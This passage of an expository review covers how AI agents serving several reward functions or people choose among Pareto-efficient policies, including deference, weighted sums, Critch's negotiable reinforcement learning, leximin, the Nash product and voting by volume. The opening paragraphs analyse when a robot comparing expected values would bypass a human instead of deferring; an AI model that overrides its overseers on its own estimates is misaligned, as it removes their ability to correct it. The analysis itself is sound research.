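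The result for a rational human can fail too. Suppose a new act changes two utility functions by either (5, −1) or (−1, 5), with equal probability. The human rejects the act in both cases because it lowers one of the functions, so deferring to her gains nothing. Acting without her raises each function by 2 on average, so a robot that compares expected values would bypass her.

When the human is rational, deferring to her keeps the baseline guarantee, since she allows only improvements. But it does not make her less conservative. If she has the first three utility functions and the robot proposes Q, she keeps Default. Deferring helps when the robot doesn't know which functions she has. If there is a 10% chance that she has the fourth function, the robot can't follow P on its own under the baseline test, but she approves P 90% of the time.

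The robot also has to learn from choices that reflect the human's real preferences. Benavoli and colleagues show that a rational human can look irrational if she has to choose between incomparable options. Someone who gives the first reward function a weight of w and the second 1 − w prefers P to S if w is above 1/3. If her weight varies around 1/3 from one day to the next, her answers will contradict each other. A robot that mistakes this for error has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore criticise the usual way of collecting preferences to train language models, which makes people pick one of two answers. They argue that people should be able to say they cannot compare the two.

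Deferring becomes less attractive if it takes up the human's time. If communication carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of her utilities never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects her decision to be worth more than the penalty. In the example with gains and losses of 4 points, it would defer to a rational human if the penalty were below 2 points.

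Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 games with a single utility function, in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge an objection by Garber and colleagues that the human and the robot may have different beliefs about the world. The guarantees then no longer hold, because the human may reject an act that would serve her well or allow one that would not.

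## What decides between policies that are all Pareto-efficient?

P and S both pass the baseline test, and neither dominates the other. With the original three reward functions, P is worth (6, 5, 4) and S is worth (4, 6, 4). *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent needs extra information about priorities to rank such policies. The rules below differ in the information they need.

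| Rule for choosing between P and S | Result | What the agent must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pick either one | P or S | Nothing |
| Add up the scores with equal weights | P | The worth of a point on different functions |
| Add up the scores with weights (1, 3, 1) | S | The worth of a point on different functions |
| Look at the lowest score, then the next lowest (leximin) | P | Score levels on different functions |
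| Multiply the gains over Default (Nash product) | P | Gains on the same function, measured from a baseline |
| Add up the shares of all policies that each one beats (Borda count) | P | Policies on the same function, with a way to count policies |

### Picking one arbitrarily

If the reward functions represent incomplete preferences, the agent may follow any of the efficient policies. It can toss a coin or take the first one it found, as long as it then keeps to that policy and does not drift into a dominated one. The agent does not have to compare the reward functions with each other, but when there are many of them, nearly every policy may be efficient, which leaves the choice largely undecided.

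The same worry comes up in debates about imprecise beliefs, where a person has many priors, as in Bewley's theory. Someone judging the very long-term effects of their actions may find that almost no action is better than another under every prior. Comparing whole plans can help a little. Suppose a friend will give $1,000 to a charity by default, $2,000 if you recommend it, and nothing if you advise against it. Under some of your beliefs, each $1,000 does 100 points of good, and under others, 100 points of harm. You can also do research that is equally likely to raise or lower this estimate by 1 point, whichever belief is right.

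If v is the value of $1,000 before the research, the four plans have these expected values:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | v |
| Always recommend the charity | 2v |
| Always advise against it | 0 |
| Do what the research favours | v + 1 |

Following the research is 1 point better than saying nothing under every belief, so silence is dominated. But the other two plans are both undominated, although one doubles the donation and the other cancels it. Even ruling out silence depends on the research having an exactly even chance of a favourable finding. If that chance is 60% under one of your beliefs and v is −100, following the research is 19 points worse than saying nothing under that belief.

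An agent might also choose among efficient policies by a criterion outside its list of reward functions, such as how easy a policy is to explain. Suppose R is the easiest to explain, S comes next and P is the hardest. The agent discards R because P dominates it, then chooses S over P. This looks odd because R is easier to explain than S, neither dominates the other, and the agent discarded R because of a policy it doesn't choose either. If ease of explanation matters in its own right, the designers should add it to the list as a reward function, and then P no longer dominates R. If it matters only when everything else is settled, S is a reasonable choice.

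### Fixed weights

With equal weights, P scores 15 and S scores 14. With weights of (1, 3, 1), S scores 26 and P scores 25. In general, S scores higher than P when the second function has more than twice the weight of the first. The third function doesn't affect the ranking because both policies score 4 on it.

The meaning of the weights depends on where the list of reward functions comes from. If exactly one function is true, the weights can be each function's probability of being the true one, and the agent should follow S if the second function is more than twice as likely as the first. If the functions belong to different people, the weights are how much each person's points should count. In both cases the agent needs a common unit for the rewards.

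Alamdari and colleagues point out that doubling all of someone's rewards leaves their best policy unchanged, so an agent that infers rewards from behaviour cannot determine the rewards' scale. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds that a weighted sum may favour whichever objectives dominate the total.

A theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 is the best-known argument for weighted sums. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, rely on it for this purpose. It makes three assumptions:

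- Each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group as a whole also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If every member finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant. By the third assumption, the group's ranking depends only on the value vector. Under expected utility, the group and each member value a coin toss between two policies at the average of the policies' separate values. On a set of value vectors that contains all such averages, a function with this property must be a weighted sum plus a constant. If the group also prefers each policy to any policy it dominates, all the weights can be positive.

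Harsanyi's theorem starts with a complete ranking of all lotteries and gives one set of weights that applies to every choice, whereas the weighted-sum theorem starts with one efficient policy and gives weights for that policy.

The usual objection is that the theorem shows that weights exist but not which ones are right. Suppose a group finds S exactly as good as a lottery with a 2/3 chance of P and a 1/3 chance of Default. The first two functions must then have equal weights, since S totals 14 and the lottery averages (2/3) × 15 + (1/3) × 12 = 14. If the group instead finds S exactly as good as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of each, the second function has two-thirds of the weight of the first. The theorem is consistent with both answers. The weights summarise a judgement about P and S that the group has already made. A group that cannot compare P with S does not have the complete ranking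 that the theorem assumes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues take the weights as given and maximise the weighted sum, subject to limits on how much any person or group may lose. This is close to the two-stage rule with tolerances. They study AI models that repeatedly choose between two options, and measure each person's welfare relative to a random choice between the two. They illustrate the results with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, language model responses and trolley problems.

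### Weights that change with the evidence

Fixed weights run into a different problem when the people an agent serves disagree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that an efficient policy must then give more weight over time to the people whose beliefs better predicted the agent's observations. He was interested in bargaining, where two companies or countries might build an AI system together instead of racing to build separate ones, if both expect to benefit from the shared one.

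In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Stuart Russell illustrate the result with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each expects 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

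A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If the weights add up to 1, the robot gives Alice the whole cake when her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake when her weight is below 1/3, and splits the cake equally in between, regardless of its colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it may mix two of these actions, but one person still expects at most 20 points.

An efficient policy instead chooses each action to maximise

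w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and U₁ and U₂ are the two people's utilities. P₁(o | a) is the first person's prior probability of the observations so far, given the agent's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first person now expects if the agent takes the action and then continues with its policy. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for the second person.

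Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice had given red a probability of 0.9 and Bob had given it 0.1, so her weight is now nine times his. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the scores for giving it all to Alice and giving it all to Bob are swapped.

The proof uses an imaginary problem in which a hidden coin determines whose beliefs are true, with w₁ and w₂ as the probabilities of the two sides. A policy's expected utility in this problem is the weighted sum of the two people's own estimates. Every efficient policy maximises such a sum for some weights, by the weighted-sum theorem. As evidence came in, an agent facing this problem would revise the coin's probabilities using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under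 that person's beliefs. So the weights on whole policies stay fixed, and only the weights for later decisions change. If both people have the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

The same thing can happen with P and S. Suppose the first two reward functions belong to two people, and the agent will see a red or green light before it chooses. The first person is 90% sure of red and the second is 90% sure of green. If the agent follows P on red and S on green, the first person expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 points and the second expects 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. Both prefer this to a fair coin toss between P and S, from which they expect 5 and 5.5 points.

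In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built an agent of this kind and ran it in FrozenLake, a small grid world. One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping in an unintended direction.

In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second person's relative weight by 0.8. After eight moves, that weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting level, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world with slips, the agent's first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

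Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing person's expected reward at each position by simulating 100 runs from there. In the world without slips, the second person stayed optimistic until the agent turned, when their expected reward fell sharply. In the world with slips, the first person knew after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

In effect, the two people have made a bet, and the loser may regret it. In the cake example, the loser gets nothing, while halving the cake would have given them 20 points. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that losing parties may be tempted to stop cooperating. The agreement was still efficient when the two people made it. By their own estimates, both preferred it to halving the cake, and any change that protected the loser would have looked worse to at least one of them.

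That reply is weaker than it sounds, because Alice and Bob can't both be right. Halving the cake gives them 40 points in total, while giving it all to one person gives 30, whatever its colour. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) constructs a similar bet, from which two people with different beliefs both expect to gain, although it lowers the weighted sum of their utilities in every possible state of the world. Someone who cares about the total would prefer that Alice and Bob compare their evidence. *Servant of Many Masters* assumes that they have already done so, know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Without that assumption, the case for shifting the weights depends on a disagreement that comparing evidence might have resolved.

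### Protecting the lowest score

Leximin extends maximin. It picks the policy whose lowest score is highest, breaks ties by the second-lowest score, then by the third-lowest, and so on. P's sorted scores are 4, 5 and 6, and S's are 4, 4 and 6, so leximin selects P. Its choice is always efficient, because leximin would rank a policy higher if it raised one score without lowering any other.

Like maximin, leximin can change its choice when a constant is added to one function. If every policy's score on the second function fell by 2 points, P would score (6, 3, 4) and S (4, 4, 4), and leximin would select S. Applying leximin to gains over the baseline avoids this. P gains 2, 1 and 0 points over Default, and S gains 0, 2 and 0. Leximin then selects P whatever units each function uses, because P improves on Default on two functions and S on only one.

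Leximin also lets the smallest improvement to a low score outweigh any loss to a higher one. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, look for a compromise between this and a plain sum. They transform each score before adding, so that losses count for more than gains of the same size. In the version that did best in their tests, a score x becomes

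ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise,

where zero stands for taking no action. A gain of 1 is then worth 0.69, a loss of 1 costs 1.72, and a loss of 2 costs 6.39.

If Default is the zero point, P scores 1.79, S scores 1.10, Q scores 0.77 and R scores 0.69. Q now ranks above Default, which scores 0, because Q's gains of 5 and 1 outweigh its loss of 1. So soft maximin alone can let a function fall below the baseline, though an agent can use it after the baseline test. The result also depends on units. If P's gain on the first function were 0.2 instead of 2, P would score 0.88 and S would rank first.

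Smith and colleagues tested their rules in four small grid worlds with two reward functions, one for completing a task and the other for avoiding side effects. In one world the agent delivered bottles that broke if it dropped them, and in another it lost points for leaving doors open. They compared the rules with an existing method that first brings the side-effect score up to a threshold and then maximises the task score. They also multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100 to see how much the units mattered. The table shows average scores over 5,000 rounds of training, on a scale where one point of side effects counts for 10 to 50 points of the task. Each pair lists the score for soft maximin first and the threshold method second.

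| World | Original rewards | Task reward × 100 | Side-effect reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 and 2.55 | 5.38 and 2.04 | −4.33 and −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 and 26.40 | 27.11 and 27.41 | 16.39 and 17.02 |
| Pushing a box | 11.06 and 10.91 | 10.86 and 9.90 | 2.97 and 10.67 |
| Doors | 4.31 and 4.51 | 4.94 and 4.01 | 2.98 and 2.06 |

Soft maximin did well when the task reward grew, but badly in some worlds when the side-effect reward grew. The methods differed in the mistakes they made while learning, and by the end of training all of them performed about equally well. The tests used only two reward functions, so they give little evidence about long lists, where Smith and colleagues expect strict maximin to leave an agent paralysed. They suggest that the agent should ask a human for help when the transformed scores rule out an action that a plain sum would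 choose and the agent has no other usable plan.

### Multiplying the gains

The Nash product multiplies the gains over the baseline instead of adding them. Changing the units of one reward function multiplies every policy's product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to a function has no effect either, because the agent counts only gains. The rule therefore requires a baseline, but it doesn't require comparing one person's points with another's.

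P and S both gain nothing on the third function, so both products are zero. If the agent leaves that function out, P's product is 2 × 1 = 2 and S's is 0 × 2 = 0, so the agent chooses P.

If the agent can also use Q in a lottery, it can gain on all three functions. The product of the gains is highest when it follows Q with probability 4/9 and S with probability 5/9, which gives gains of about 2.22, 0.67 and 0.44. Unlike the lottery that maximises the smallest gain, this one stays the same when the units of the reward functions change.

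Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example where maximizing the product of the rewards selects an outcome that no weighted sum ranks first. A taxi has three time steps to serve two neighbourhoods. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each, for totals of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). A weighted sum ranks (1, 1) above (3, 0) only if the second neighbourhood has more than twice the weight of the first, and above (0, 2) only if the first has more weight than the second. No weights meet both conditions, but the product is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other two.

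If the agent tosses a coin to choose between (3, 0) and (0, 2), the expected totals are (1.5, 1), which dominate (1, 1) and have a product of 1.5. But on any given day, one neighbourhood gets no rides, so the product of the actual totals is 0. Peng and colleagues therefore maximise the expected product, which is higher for (1, 1), rather than the product of the expected totals. They accept that the product of the expected totals makes sense for a decision the agent repeats many times. But an agent that cares about balance in every run may reject an efficient policy.

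Maximising the expected product also makes planning harder, because the best action depends on past rewards as well as the current state. Suppose the agent can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) from now on. If it considered only future rewards, it would choose (1, 1), since the products are 1 and 0. But if it has already earned (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) or (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so it should choose (10, 0). Peng and colleagues plan backwards over the state, the time left and the rewards so far, with those rewards rounded to a grid. They prove that the result is close to optimal if small changes in rewards have only small effects on the objective. The method is practical only with a few reward functions, because the number of grid points grows very quickly as functions are added.

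The Nash product also gives groups some protection. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a joint statement as a sequential decision problem in which each word or part of a word is an action. According to the paper, no group can do better with its proportional share of control than it does under the policy with the highest Nash product. In simulations, a policy that maximised the sum of utilities lacked this property, and groups could object to it more strongly as people's preferences became more extreme.

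### Voting over policies

Voting rules avoid the problem of units because they use only the order in which each person ranks the options, but simple majority voting can produce a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes a robot judged by position, speed and stability, where an option wins if it is better on two of the three. With the value vectors (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

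The Borda count avoids such circles. In an ordinary election, it gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. There are far too many policies to rank one by one, so Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead. Each policy corresponds to a point in a polytope, given by its state-action frequencies scaled to add up to 1. A policy's rank for one person is the share of the polytope's volume that scores lower on that person's reward function, which is also the chance that the policy beats a point drawn uniformly at random from the polytope. The policy's Borda count is the sum of these shares across people.

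We can apply this to P and S by treating the running example as a single decision among five actions, so that the polytope contains every lottery over the five policies. P beats 73% of the lotteries on the first function and 92% on the second, while S beats none on the first and all of them on the second. Neither beats any on the third. The fractions sum to 1.65 for P and 1 for S, so P ranks higher.

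Alamdari and colleagues adapt several other ideas from voting theory, including quantile fairness, which looks for a policy that everyone ranks as high as possible. They prove that, for any number of people, there is a policy that every person ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume. No higher guarantee holds in general. For example, suppose there is one state with three actions, and each of three people wants the agent to avoid a different action. Any policy takes at least one of these actions at least a third of the time, and the person who dislikes that action ranks the policy above at most (2/3)² = 4/9 of the volume. With more people and actions, this limit falls towards 1/e.

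The agent can find the fairest policy by this measure with a series of linear programmes. For each trial rank, it calculates the score each person needs and checks whether any policy gives everyone the score they need. It then picks the policy with the highest total score from those that do, which makes the result efficient for the same reason as in the tie-break. Other voting rules are harder to compute. Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is NP-hard, even approximately, and the difficulty of the Borda count is an open question. Alamdari and colleagues used mixed-integer programmes for both.

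They tested the rules on a problem with five warehouses and an inspector who can visit only one at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, each of ten people cared about a random selection of warehouses. The rewards had arbitrary scales. The table shows averages over ten random cases, with each person's result rescaled so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. Lower is better for the Gini index, a measure of inequality, and higher is better for the geometric mean.

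| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The voting rules did much better, but the test favored them because the reward scales carried no information and rescaling the results removed them again. If one person's rewards were larger because more was at stake for them, ignoring the difference would be a flaw.

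Volume also depends on how the modeller describes the problem. If the running example had a great many extra actions, each worth (7, 5.5, 3), the agent would never follow one, because they all fail the baseline test on the third function. But nearly every lottery would score close to 7 on the first function and 5.5 on the second. P would beat almost none of these lotteries on either function, while S would still beat them all on the second. S would then win, although P and S had not changed.

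*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explicitly addresses this dependence when choosing a statement that a divided group can accept. It builds on the proportional veto core, another idea that Alamdari and colleagues applied to policies. A group with 30% of the voters can block an option if its members all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. When there are infinitely many possible statements, defining these percentages of alternatives requires a probability distribution over the statements, which can be specified by, for instance, sampling from a language model. Chooi and colleagues say that this distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters, since it determines how much each group can block.

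Their method samples statements and voters, then has each voter in turn strike out the statements they like least. It finds a statement within a margin ε of being unblockable, and halving ε takes about four times as many samples. They prove that no method can do substantially better. In tests with simulated voters, common voting rules sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups could have blocked.

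People may also misreport their preferences to get the policy they want. With equal weights, the owner of the second reward function could change the choice from P to S by tripling all the scores they report. Voting by volume prevents this, but Alamdari and colleagues expect that people could still gain by misreporting their rankings, as they can under most voting rules.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that give nobody a reason to lie. One is random dictatorship, the fallback in Davidad's proposal, in which a randomly drawn person chooses the policy. If the draw is between the owners of the first two functions and only P and S are available, each policy has an equal chance. To keep people honest, the rule ignores how strongly they prefer a policy, so the odds would be the same if P were 200 points better for the first person instead of 2. The rule can also miss a compromise that is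 nearly as good for each person as their favourite policy, even if everyone would prefer it to the lottery.
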